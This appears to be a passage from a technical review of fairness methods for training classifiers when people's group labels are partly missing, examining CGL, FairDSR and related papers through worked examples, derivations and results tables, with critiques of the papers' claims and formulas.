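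In effect, the search rejects a band of predictions only if more than half of them are wrong. With two groups and good calibration, no such band exists, because confidence never falls below 50%. CGL would then accept every prediction, except when a small validation set happens to contain a band with mostly errors, such as the five out of eight in the table. With four groups, confidence can be as low as 25%, and many predictions may be more likely wrong than right. CGL should therefore help more when there are several groups.

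At a threshold of 1, CGL draws every missing group label at random, and at a threshold of 0 it accepts every prediction. This matches the text and algorithm in Jung and colleagues' paper, but the caption to their threshold experiment reverses the two. In that experiment, on UTKFace with 10% of the group labels, an intermediate threshold gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than either extreme. The search on the validation set found a threshold close to the best one.

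### When a random label is better than a predicted one

Suppose 100 loan applicants would repay, half of them men. The lender approves 50 applicants who each have a 60% chance of being a man, and refuses 50 who each have a 40% chance. On average, 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women get a loan, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.20. A *hard label* assigns each person to their more likely group, so all the approved applicants are labelled men, all the refused applicants are labelled women, and the gap appears to be 1. With random labels, the measured gap averages 0, which misses the real gap but is much closer to 0.20 than 1 is.

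The first proposition of Jung and colleagues extends this comparison to other probabilities. It considers how much a single approved person x adds to the gap:

P(X = x | A = man, Y = 1) − P(X = x | A = woman, Y = 1)

Let p be the true probability that this person is a man, and q the share of men among everyone who would repay. By Bayes' rule, the contribution equals

P(X = x | Y = 1) × [p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)]

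The first factor is the person's share of the people who would repay, which is 1/100 in the example. With equal numbers of men and women, q is 0.5 and the bracket simplifies to 4p − 2. The bracket becomes 2 with a hard label, which replaces p with 1, and 0 with a random label, which replaces p with q.

| True probability of being a man | True contribution | With a hard label | With a random label | Closer to the truth |
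|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | Random label |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | Equally close |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | Hard label |

A random label gives the better approximation when the probability is below 0.75, and a hard label does when it is above. The 50 approved applicants in the example contribute 0.4 units each, so the true gap is 50 × 0.4/100 = 0.20.

For other group shares, the crossover is (1 + q)/2, where q is the predicted group's share of the people who would repay. If men make up 90% of those people, the lender should accept a prediction of "man" only above 95%, but a prediction of "woman" above 55%. CGL applies one threshold to both. Its search also has a different aim from the proposition. With equal group shares, a random label is better under the proposition when the predicted group's probability is below 75%, but the search tends to keep any prediction that is more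 likely right than wrong.

Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that the proposition compares each person's contribution, not the total gap, in which errors can cancel. Their proof assumes that hard labels leave the overall group shares unchanged. It also uses the true probability of a person's group given both their features and their outcome, but CGL's attribute classifier sees only the features. Jung and colleagues defend this simplification by citing group accuracy above 85%, which is weak support because a classifier can usually pick the right group and still give poor probabilities.

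Their second proposition shows why the random label has to be drawn according to the group shares among people with the same outcome. If it is, p equals q, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, and the person adds nothing to the gap. The fairness constraint then gives no reason to change the decision about that person, while their known outcome still helps to make the model accurate. If 60% of the people who would repay were men and the label were chosen by a coin toss, the bracket would be 0.5/0.6 − 0.5/0.4, or about −0.42, and each approved person of unknown sex would count as partial evidence of favouring women.

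The contribution is zero only on average, because each draw puts the person wholly in one group. The random labels also shrink the gap that the training procedure measures. Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 creditworthy women and 80 of 100 creditworthy men whose sex it knows, and 70% of another 200 creditworthy applicants with random labels. The measured rates are 65% and 75%, so a gap of 20 percentage points among the known applicants appears as 10. Under a fixed limit on the gap, random labels would loosen the constraint. Jung and colleagues could offset this in their experiments because they tuned the strength of the fairness penalty separately for each way of assigning groups.

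### Results on faces and criminal records

Jung and colleagues combined CGL with FairHSIC, MFD and LBC. MFD trains a network to imitate the features of an ordinarily trained one, with a penalty that draws the groups' features together. LBC repeatedly reweights the training examples. For each combination, they chose the penalty strength with the smallest worst-case gap among models that kept at least 95% of ordinary training's accuracy, or 90% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records.

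These are the worst-case gaps on UTKFace, in percentage points, when 10% of the photographs had group labels:

| Groups used for the other 90% | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (those photographs left out) | 36.0 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| All random | 37.3 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| All predicted | 35.8 | 33.5 | 36.5 |
| CGL | 27.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |

With MFD, CGL's gap was 8.5 points smaller than with all predicted groups, and close to the 24.0-point gap that MFD achieved with every true group label. Accuracy was also higher, at 82.2% compared with 79.2%. The improvements for FairHSIC and LBC were no larger than the standard deviations over four runs. The comparison slightly favours the plain predicted groups, because in Jung and colleagues' published code, the classifier that predicts them trains on the whole labelled set, while CGL holds some of it back to choose the threshold.

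On CelebA, the task was to predict blond hair, the groups were men and women, and between 25% and 1% of the photographs had group labels. CGL had a smaller gap than plain predicted groups in nine of twelve comparisons. Most of the differences were small, as one would expect with two groups. With 1% of the labels, MFD's gap was 10.8 with CGL and 11.4 with all predicted groups, and FairHSIC's gaps were 13.6 and 13.3 respectively. One exception was LBC with 10% of the labels, where CGL reduced the gap from 26.1 to 17.5, although this is an average of only two runs. Drawing all the missing groups at random was much worse, with gaps between 32 and 49 points at 1% of the labels.

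Leaving out the photographs without group labels did less harm on CelebA than on UTKFace. With 5% of the labels, MFD trained on the labelled photographs alone had a smaller gap than MFD with CGL (6.7 against 7.8), but its accuracy was three points lower. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs, so even 5% of them is a large training set.

The COMPAS experiment used 5,000 records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the groups were Caucasian and non-Caucasian. In all eight comparisons with MFD and FairHSIC, CGL had a smaller gap than plain predicted groups, by 0.1 to 3.8 points. Training on the labelled records alone gave a still smaller gap when labels were scarcest. For MFD with 10% of the labels, it was 7.2 points, compared with 13.6 for CGL. But the smaller gap may come more from poor predictions than from fairer training. When MFD was trained on the labelled records alone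 with 50% of the labels, its gap was 17.1 points, and losing most of that data is unlikely to have made the training fairer. With 10% of the labels, FairHSIC was only 59.0% accurate when trained on the labelled records alone, compared with 63.6% with CGL. Gaps are hard to compare when accuracy differs, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap. Jung and colleagues therefore drew accuracy-fairness tradeoff curves for MFD with 10% of the labels, and CGL's curve was better than that of plain predicted groups.

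CGL did not work well with *adversarial debiasing*, which trains the task classifier so that a second network cannot recover people's groups from it. Jung and colleagues report this method only for COMPAS, because it performed poorly on photographs. The worst-case gaps were:

| Share of records with group labels | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled records only | 16.3 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
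| All random | 12.4 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| All predicted | 16.2 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| CGL | 13.8 | 14.7 | 18.0 | 13.2 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that CGL was fairer than the alternatives in most cases. It beat plain predicted groups in three of the four columns, but it never had the smallest gap, and it had the largest with 25% of the labels. They attribute the result at 25% to the method's sensitivity to wrong group labels.

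### Adding photographs from another collection

CGL also lets a developer add data without group labels. Jung and colleagues trained an attribute classifier on all of UTKFace and used it to assign groups to 73,377 photographs from FairFace, a collection with a balanced mix of people. They kept FairFace's age labels but hid its ethnicity labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
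| Ordinary, UTKFace | 80.3% | 39.0 |
| MFD, UTKFace | 83.5% | 25.0 |
| Ordinary, UTKFace and FairFace | 81.2% | 24.0 |
| MFD with CGL, UTKFace and FairFace | 84.4% | 19.5 |

MFD's gap fell from 25.0 to 19.5 with the extra photographs, but ordinary training on the larger collection, without any fairness method, had a gap of 24.0. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more varied data, and the fairness training with CGL accounts for the last 4.5 points. The experiment did not compare CGL with plain predicted groups, so we cannot tell how much the random labels contributed.

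Another approach is to remove the uncertain people from the training data. Jung and colleagues tried this with UPS, a semi-supervised method that repeatedly trains the attribute classifier and filters out uncertain predictions. Combined with LBC on UTKFace, UPS was less accurate than CGL, especially when group labels were scarce, and usually less fair. When UPS removes a person whose ethnicity is uncertain, it also loses that person's known age.

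### The attribute classifier behind the results

The attribute classifier on UTKFace became less accurate as group labels grew scarcer. Replacing uncertain predictions with random groups lowered the accuracy further:

| Share of photographs with group labels | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicted groups | 87.88% | 86.11% | 82.82% | 77.73% |
| Accuracy after CGL's random draws | 87.24% | 85.81% | 82.59% | 75.21% |

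With 10% of the group labels, CGL made the assigned groups 2.5 points less accurate but, when used with MFD, reduced the gap by 8.5 points. The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number in training, as it can in measurement.

The classifier was also overconfident, giving more than 65% of its predictions a confidence above 90%. Overconfidence alone does not harm CGL, which needs only the order of the scores. If every score is inflated but the order stays the same, the search finds a higher threshold and keeps the predicted labels for the same people. Calibration would matter to a developer who took a threshold such as 75% directly from the first proposition.

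The scores did put predictions in a useful order. With the best threshold, Jung and colleagues could tell right predictions from wrong ones 85.43% of the time. This result is hard to judge because they do not say what share of the labels was available. Assuming that every prediction is right would score about 78% with 10% of the labels and 83% with 25%. Photographs with low-confidence predictions tended to have poor lighting, unusual angles or low quality. Jung and colleagues suggest that an attribute classifier trained to estimate its own uncertainty could improve CGL. Kenfack and colleagues later built a method around such a classifier and compared it with CGL.

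To find out what CGL could achieve if it identified every wrong prediction, Jung and colleagues tested an "oracle" that replaces each one with a random group. With MFD on UTKFace, the oracle had a much smaller gap than plain predicted groups, and CGL's gap was close to the oracle's. They infer that assigning random labels where the prediction is uncertain matters more than correcting the confident mistakes that remain. But they describe the test inconsistently. They state that the oracle was exactly as accurate as the attribute classifier, although a random choice among four groups would sometimes be right, which would raise its accuracy. In the results caption, they describe a different test, in which the errors fall on randomly chosen people. In either case, random errors led to a smaller gap than the attribute classifier's own mistakes.

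### Wrong labels compared with missing ones

CGL assumes that a wrong group label does more harm than no label. *FairSplit*, published in October 2026, allows a direct test of this because its CelebA experiment removed group labels in some runs and flipped them at random between man and woman in others. Removing a label takes the photograph out of the fairness training, and under the second proposition a random label has the same effect on average. With every label correct, the method reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 points to 18.3.

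| Share of group labels affected | Gap when missing | Gap when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels did as much damage as removing 30%, and flipping 30% removed the whole benefit of the method. This supports CGL's assumption and roughly indicates how accurate predictions must be to be worth using. If one flipped label is as bad as three missing ones, it removes the correct label it replaced and cancels out two more. A batch of predictions would then help only if more than two in three were right. This threshold is higher than the one in two implied by CGL's search and lower than the 75% in the first proposition.

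The estimate comes from one method on one dataset, and the experimenters did not adjust the strength of the fairness penalty when they flipped the labels. With 30% of them flipped, the model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people, rose from 80.4% to 85.5%, about the level of ordinary training. The penalty had apparently stopped affecting the model, and a stronger one might have recovered some of the benefit. The flips were also random, whereas an attribute classifier makes mistakes about particular kinds of people.

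*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues, May 2026) includes an experiment with errors of that second kind. The paper is about *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. Ordinary distillation matches the average of the real examples, so the largest group dominates. The paper's method, COBRA, first averages each group separately and then weights the groups equally, so it needs group labels.

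When labels are missing, Moslemi and colleagues fill them in by clustering. They sort all the images into clusters by their pixels, find the most common group among the labelled images in each cluster, and assign it to the cluster's unlabelled images. This procedure has no confidence threshold, so a cluster with a majority of 51% gets the same treatment as one with 99%. They tested it on four image collections, in two of which the "groups" are artificial colours. The worst-case gaps, with ten synthetic images per class, were:

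| Group labels known | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | Faces | Colour and greyscale photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7 | 33.8 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 18.2 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 43.5 |
| 25% | 30.4 | 60.5 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 5% | 54.7 | 81.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary distillation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 56.3 |

COBRA had a smaller gap than ordinary distillation in every case. It kept most of this advantage on the coloured digits when three quarters of the labels were missing, but lost most of it on the faces and photographs when only a quarter were missing.

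Clustering could have mislabelled at most 25% of the images in that case. When Moslemi and colleagues instead made 20% of all group labels wrong at random, the gap was 28.1 on the faces and 31.5 on the photographs, compared with 34.6 and 43.5 with clustering. Errors that depend on how the images look seem to do more damage than random ones, which agrees with the oracle test.

The faces and the photographs each have two groups, so flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about anyone's group, and COBRA should do no better than ordinary distillation. Yet on the photographs its gap was 37.0, compared with 56.3 for ordinary distillation. Part of COBRA's improvement must therefore come from something other than the group labels, unless the corruption differed from its description. In the equivalent test in *FairSplit*, the benefit disappeared completely.

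## FairDSR: training an attribute classifier that reports its uncertainty

CGL uses whatever confidence scores the attribute classifier produces, whereas Kenfack and colleagues try to produce better ones. Their method, FairDSR, has two stages. The first trains a neural network to predict each person's group and give every prediction an uncertainty score, using Monte Carlo dropout and a semi-supervised training method from medical imaging. The second trains the task classifier with a fairness method, in the main version only on people whose predicted group has low uncertainty.

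### Dropout in training and at prediction time

A neural network passes each record through layers of units, each of which calculates a number from the previous layer's outputs. During training, *dropout* sets a random selection of these numbers to zero, chosen anew for each record. Because any unit's output may be set to zero, the network cannot depend too heavily on one unit, which reduces overfitting.

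Developers normally switch dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate, so a lender that enters the same applicant twice gets the same probability. With Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves dropout on and runs each applicant through the network several times. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, so over four passes the probability that the applicant is a man might be 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.85. The average, 0.875, is the prediction.

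Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why the variation between passes can represent uncertainty about the model. Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights, but many other settings might fit 200 labelled applications about as well and give different answers for an unusual applicant. A Bayesian model keeps all the settings and gives each a probability based on the data and on prior assumptions. This distribution is the *posterior*, and the prediction for an applicant x is an average over it:

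P(man | x) = ∫ P(man | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω

Here ω stands for all the network's weights. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a neural network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω). A draw from q takes the learned weights and removes random units. To fit q, one minimises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Gal and Ghahramani show that, after some approximations, this amounts to minimising the usual dropout training loss, which consists of the prediction error with random units removed and a penalty on large weights. Ordinary dropout training therefore already fits q. Each pass at prediction time uses one draw from q, and the average of T passes approximates the integral:

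P(man | x) ≈ (1/T) × [P(man | x, ω₁) + … + P(man | x, ω_T)]

The argument does not guarantee that the uncertainty is the right size, because q may approximate the posterior poorly. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, found gaps in the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on handwritten digits. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), Monte Carlo dropout and another approximate Bayesian network flagged different digits as uncertain, apparently because they approximate the posterior differently.

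The *dropout rate*, the share of units removed, also affects the result. At a rate of zero, the passes do not vary, however little data the network has seen. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, notes that lower rates reduce the uncertainty of a network of fixed size. *Concrete Dropout*, by Gal, Hron and Kendall, states that good calibration requires a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models. Kenfack and colleagues do not state the rate they used.

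### The uncertainty score

FairDSR's score is the entropy of the averaged prediction. If p is the average probability that the applicant is a man, then

u = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For the applicant above, p is 0.875 and u is 0.117 + 0.260 = 0.377. The score is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when p is 0.5.

With two groups, each score corresponds to exactly one level of confidence:

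| Uncertainty score | Probability of the predicted group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.693 | 0.50 |

Kenfack and colleagues chose an entropy cutoff of 0.30 for Adult and 0.60 for COMPAS. This meant accepting a predicted group if its averaged probability was at least 0.91 on Adult or at least 0.71 on COMPAS. The applicant in the example would pass only the COMPAS cutoff. That cutoff is close to the maximum entropy of 0.693, and even with good calibration, nearly three in ten of the predictions right at it would be wrong.

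No single cutoff suits every dataset. On LSAC, a set of law school records in which the groups are men and women, the lowest uncertainty score was 0.62, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.69, so Adult's cutoff of 0.30 would have excluded every record from the training data.

The entropy score therefore ranks people exactly as confidence computed from the averaged probability would. Any advantage over the confidence of a single ordinary network must come from averaging the passes or from how FairDSR trains the network.

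### Uninformative features and disagreement between passes

The score, like a single network's confidence, cannot separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. Suppose four passes for one applicant all give a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the features contain no information about sex. For another applicant, two passes give 0 and two give 1, so each pass is certain but the passes disagree. Both applicants have an average of 0.5 and a score of 0.693.

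*Mutual information* does separate the two cases. It is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual passes:

I = H(average of the passes) − average of H(each pass)

| Four passes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.377 | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

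Smith and Gal interpret mutual information as how much one would expect to learn about the network's weights from the true answer for this person. In the second row, every version of the network gives each sex a probability of one half, so the answer would not favour any version. In the third row, it would rule out half of the versions. In the first row, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the features, by the network's estimate.

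*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes mutual information as the part of uncertainty that can be reduced, although Young's proofs show that more data from the same source may not reduce it. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the passes is, up to a constant, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the genomics study, mutual information and the standard deviation of the passes ranked test samples almost identically, both for a Bayesian network and for a set of separately trained networks.

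Entropy suits FairDSR better than mutual information does. The second stage needs predicted groups that are likely to be right, and a filter based on mutual information alone would accept the applicant whose four passes all gave 0.5. Low entropy also rules out strong disagreement among the passes, since mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. Mutual information would be more useful to a lender deciding whose sex to ask about, because it identifies people whose answers would improve the attribute classifier. Awasthi and colleagues' active sampling looks for probabilities near 50%, so it cannot distinguish these people from those whose features are uninformative.

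### The student and the teacher

FairDSR trains two networks with the same layers, both with dropout between the hidden layers. The *student* learns from the data in the usual way. The *teacher* provides the uncertainty scores and a second set of predictions for the student to match. Their inputs are all the features except the outcome that the task classifier will predict. A training step has four parts:

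1. Run the teacher several times on records from both the labelled and unlabelled sets, with dropout on, and calculate each record's uncertainty score.
2. Calculate the student's *supervised loss* on the labelled records.
3. Calculate its *consistency loss* on records from either set whose score is below a training cutoff R.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the supervised loss plus λ times the consistency loss, then move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

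The supervised loss is the standard cross-entropy:

L_s = −(1/n_L) × Σ [a ln f(x) + (1 − a) ln(1 − f(x))]

The sum runs over the n_L labelled records, a is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and f(x) is the student's probability that x is a man. Kenfack and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would train the student to predict the wrong group. For a man, a probability of 0.9 gives ln 0.9 = −0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives the lower value of −2.30.

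The consistency loss is

L_c = (1/n) × Σ [z_student(x) − z_teacher(x)]², summed over records with u(x) < R

where n is the number of records in both sets. Kenfack and colleagues compare the networks' raw outputs, or *logits*, here written z, before their conversion into probabilities. In a network with a single output, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of 4 to 0.98. Differences between confident predictions therefore count heavily. A student at 0.98 and a teacher at 0.88 are two logits apart, while the same ten-point difference between 0.60 and 0.50 is only 0.4 logits.

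After the student's update, the teacher's weights become a moving average:

new teacher weights = 0.99 × old teacher weights + 0.01 × student weights

The average smooths out the student's fluctuations from step to step. Its starting values still have half their influence after 69 updates. Kenfack and colleagues write that the update takes place once per epoch (a full pass through the data), whereas the methods they build on update the teacher after every batch of records. Anyone rebuilding FairDSR should check this detail, because with one update per epoch, it would take 69 epochs to halve the influence of the teacher's starting values.

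The cutoff R applies only while the attribute classifier is training. The values 0.30 and 0.60 above are for a separate cutoff, H, which is applied after training and determines whose predicted group the task classifier may use.

### Where the parts come from, and the missing settings

The teacher comes from *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017). In earlier methods, a single network trained on targets it had produced itself for unlabelled examples. Tarvainen and Valpola warn that this can cause confirmation bias, as with pseudo-labels, if the targets count too heavily in training. Averaging the network's weights gives better targets. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labelled digits, their method reduced the error rate from 27.8% to 4.4%. With all 73,257 labels, it reduced the error rate only from 2.75% to 2.50%.

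Yu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-ensembling Model for Semi-supervised 3D Left Atrium Segmentation*, added the uncertainty filter. They trained networks to outline a chamber of the heart in magnetic resonance scans, using 16 scans with expert outlines and 64 without. They used Monte Carlo dropout to compute an entropy score for each point in a scan, and trained the student network to match the teacher's predictions only where the score was low.

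The main measure was the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true regions. It was 86.0% with the 16 labelled scans alone, 88.2% with an ordinary teacher and 88.9% with the filter, so most of the improvement in overlap came from the teacher. The filter helped more with large errors at the boundary, reducing a measure of these from 10.6 to 7.3 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan).

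Kenfack and colleagues report a batch size of 256 and the Adam optimiser, a common training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001. They do not give the dropout rate, the number of passes, the sizes of the layers or the constants for the warm-up described below. Kenfack and colleagues have published their code, including a file called demographic_predictor.py that trains the attribute classifier. Yu and colleagues' settings are another starting point, though they chose them for images:

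- **Passes and dropout:** eight passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5.
- **Weight of the consistency loss:** λ = 0.1 × exp(−5(1 − t/t_max)²), where t is the current step and t_max the last. It rises from 0.0007 at the start to 0.029 halfway through and 0.1 at the end.
- **Training cutoff:** R rises from three quarters of the maximum entropy (0.52) to the maximum (0.693).

This gradual *warm-up* matters because the teacher's predictions are almost uninformative at the start. With λ near zero, the student first learns from true group labels, and the teacher's predictions gain influence as they improve. FairDSR also changes both λ and R gradually. With Yu and colleagues' values, R initially excludes predictions with an averaged probability below about 0.79, but by the end it excludes almost none. The student would then also be trained to match the teacher's near-50/50 predictions of people's sex.

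The two methods also average the consistency loss differently. Yu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of records that pass the filter, whereas FairDSR's formula divides it by the total number of records. If 30% of records pass and their average squared difference is 0.04, the loss is 0.04 for Yu and colleagues and 0.012 for FairDSR. The same value of λ will therefore have a different effect in each method.

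More passes make the score more repeatable. The four probabilities in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.065, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.03. An applicant close to the 0.91 cutoff could fall on either side of it in different runs. Eight passes would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

### Does the consistency loss improve the uncertainty estimates?

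To test the consistency loss, Kenfack and colleagues set λ to zero on Adult and trained the student on the labelled set alone. The mean uncertainty was 0.19 ± 0.08 without the loss and 0.15 ± 0.12 with it. They take this as a sign that the loss makes the student focus on people whose group it can predict with low uncertainty. The task classifier also had a better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness with the loss.

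Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the predictions are accurate enough to justify it. The consistency loss doesn't use true group memberships, so it falls as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's, even when the teacher's are wrong.

The loss can also lower the score without any new evidence about a person's sex. The student and teacher run with different units randomly dropped, so the loss favours weights whose output changes little under dropout. Suppose two passes for an applicant give logits of 0 and 4, or probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. The probabilities average 0.74, which gives a score of 0.57. If training moves both logits to 2, each pass gives 0.88 and the score falls to 0.37. The applicant would now pass COMPAS's cutoff by a wide margin.

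The extra confidence may still be justified. If women and men form separate clusters in the data, the unlabelled records help the student place its boundary between them, and the student should become more certain. Testing this requires comparing the uncertainty scores with actual mistakes. Kenfack and colleagues give the mean uncertainty and accuracy for three datasets, which is enough for a rough check.

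If a classifier is well calibrated, a prediction with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong. The prediction's entropy is at least 2 ln 2 × (1 − c), or 1.386 times that chance, with equality only at confidences of 50% and 100%. The classifier's mean uncertainty (entropy) must therefore be at least 1.386 times its error rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the predicted groups | Reported mean uncertainty | Minimum with good calibration |
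|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS | 72% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| New Adult (US census data from 2018) | 68% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

On Adult and New Adult, the reported uncertainty is below the minimum for a well-calibrated classifier with the same error rate. A well-calibrated classifier with a mean uncertainty of 0.15 would be wrong about at most 11% of people, but the error rate on Adult was 15%. On COMPAS, the uncertainty is at the minimum, which a well-calibrated classifier could reach only if it were either completely certain or completely unsure about each defendant. If the accuracy and uncertainty figures describe the same network, FairDSR's attribute classifier is overconfident on at least two of the three datasets. Without the consistency loss, the mean uncertainty on Adult was 0.19, which is still too low for a 15% error rate but closer to the minimum, so the loss may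 have made overconfidence worse on that dataset.

Overconfidence does not necessarily harm the second stage. Kenfack and colleagues tune the cutoff H for each dataset, so, as with CGL, the order of the scores matters more than their size. The better tradeoff curve suggests that the consistency loss may have improved this order. The wider spread of scores (0.12 against 0.08) would also help a cutoff separate people if the lowest scores belong to correct predictions. A developer can test this by holding back some group labels and counting the mistakes below the cutoff, with and without the consistency loss.

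## FairDSR: results when fairness is enforced only on confident predictions

FairDSR's attribute classifier gives every person in the unlabelled set a predicted group and an uncertainty score. The lender can then train its task classifier in three ways.

In the main variant, which Kenfack and colleagues call *certain*, the lender discards every applicant whose uncertainty is above the cutoff H. It trains on the rest with the exponentiated gradient method, treating their predicted sex as true. The task classifier therefore can't learn from the discarded applicants' repayment records, whereas CGL keeps these applicants and assigns them random groups. The *weighted* variant keeps everyone but gives more weight to applicants with lower uncertainty. The *uncertain* variant trains only on applicants with uncertain predictions, without a fairness constraint. Kenfack and colleagues offer it because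 of the ethical risks of inferring people's sex, but the lender must still run the attribute classifier on every applicant to identify those whose predicted sex is uncertain.

### Does an unpredictable group protect people?

The variants are based on the shared hypothesis that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is hard to predict from their features. If so, the lender has little reason to constrain decisions about these people, and constraints based on guesses about their group may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

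For demographic parity, a short calculation supports the hypothesis. Suppose half the applicants are men, and the lender approves a share α of the men and a smaller share β of the women. Someone who guesses that all approved applicants are men and all refused applicants are women will be right about this share of them:

½α + ½(1 − β) = ½ + ½(α − β)

The guess is right 62% of the time with the approval rates from the first loan example, 54% and 30%. The lender's decisions depend only on the features, so the best attribute classifier that uses the same features must be at least this accurate. If that classifier's accuracy is a, the demographic parity gap cannot exceed 2a − 1.

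The table applies this ceiling to the five datasets that Kenfack and colleagues used. The gaps come from a logistic regression model trained without fairness constraints. The ceilings are rough because the calculation assumes equal-sized groups and an attribute classifier as good as the features allow.

| Dataset | Mean uncertainty | Accuracy of predicted groups | Rough ceiling on the gap | Demographic parity gap |
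|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.15 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | 0.21 | 83% | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS | 0.39 | 72% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| New Adult | 0.42 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| LSAC | 0.66 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.014 |

Kenfack and colleagues conclude that gaps are larger where uncertainty is lower. COMPAS is an exception, because its groups are harder to predict than those of Adult or CelebA, yet it has the largest gap of the five datasets. The calculation explains how this can happen, since a low ceiling forces the gap to be small, as on LSAC, but a higher ceiling allows a gap of almost any size.

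The ceiling does not apply to the equal opportunity gap. In world B of the earlier example, employment was independent of sex, so an attribute classifier would have been equally uncertain for everyone. The lender approved half the men and half the women, so the demographic parity gap was 0, but the equal opportunity gap was 1. FairDSR's attribute classifier doesn't use the outcome, so its uncertainty score cannot identify such a case.

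### Results on four datasets

Kenfack and colleagues treated a random 20% of each dataset as the labelled set and hid the groups of the other 80%. They trained the task classifiers on 70% of these unlabelled records and tested them on the remaining 30%, using the true groups to measure the gaps. On Adult, this gave about 9,800 labelled records, 27,400 for training and 11,700 for testing. They did not test training the task classifier directly on the labelled set, which a lender could do if it also knew whether those applicants repaid.

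The next table shows accuracy and the demographic parity gap, averaged over seven runs. All the task classifiers are logistic regression models. On CelebA they predict whether annotators called a face attractive, and on LSAC they predict whether a law student will pass the bar exam. There are no equivalent results for New Adult.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | LSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
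| No constraint | 85.1%, 0.171 | 68.1%, 0.285 | 80.3%, 0.176 | 79.3%, 0.014 |
| True groups | 82.9%, 0.005 | 63.4%, 0.032 | 78.2%, 0.008 | 79.6%, 0.004 |
| All predicted groups | 82.9%, 0.009 | 63.4%, 0.049 | 80.0%, 0.008 | 79.2%, 0.018 |
| CGL | 83.4%, 0.009 | 61.2%, 0.032 | 78.2%, 0.008 | 76.5%, 0.005 |
| FairDSR, certain | 83.0%, 0.007 | 67.6%, 0.085 | 79.3%, 0.003 | 80.5%, 0.001 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 84.6%, 0.032 | 67.2%, 0.027 | 79.9%, 0.038 | 80.6%, 0.008 |
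| FairDSR, uncertain | 82.5%, 0.106 | 67.1%, 0.272 | 78.2%, 0.071 | 79.4%, 0.015 |

On Adult, the certain variant's gap is 0.002 smaller than those of CGL and plain predicted groups, but each of these gaps has a standard deviation of at least 0.005 across runs. CGL is also slightly more accurate. These results do not support the claim by Kenfack and colleagues that the certain variant significantly outperforms CGL on all datasets. There was little room for improvement on Adult, because plain predicted groups already did almost as well as true ones.

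The certain variant did better on Adult when the task classifier was a small neural network. It had an accuracy of 81.8% and a gap of 0.009, compared with 79.5% and 0.029 for plain predicted groups, and 80.0% and 0.009 for CGL. These results are better evidence for the method than those with logistic regression.

On COMPAS, the certain variant was 4.2 points more accurate than plain predicted groups, but its demographic parity gap was wider (0.085 against 0.049). The two methods trade accuracy against fairness differently, so these figures alone cannot show which is better. The weighted variant was better than plain predicted groups on both measures, with a smaller gap and accuracy 3.8 points higher. Kenfack and colleagues describe the weighted variant as more accurate but less fair than the certain one. This fits the results on Adult and CelebA, but on COMPAS the weighted variant had a much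 smaller gap than the certain one at about the same accuracy.

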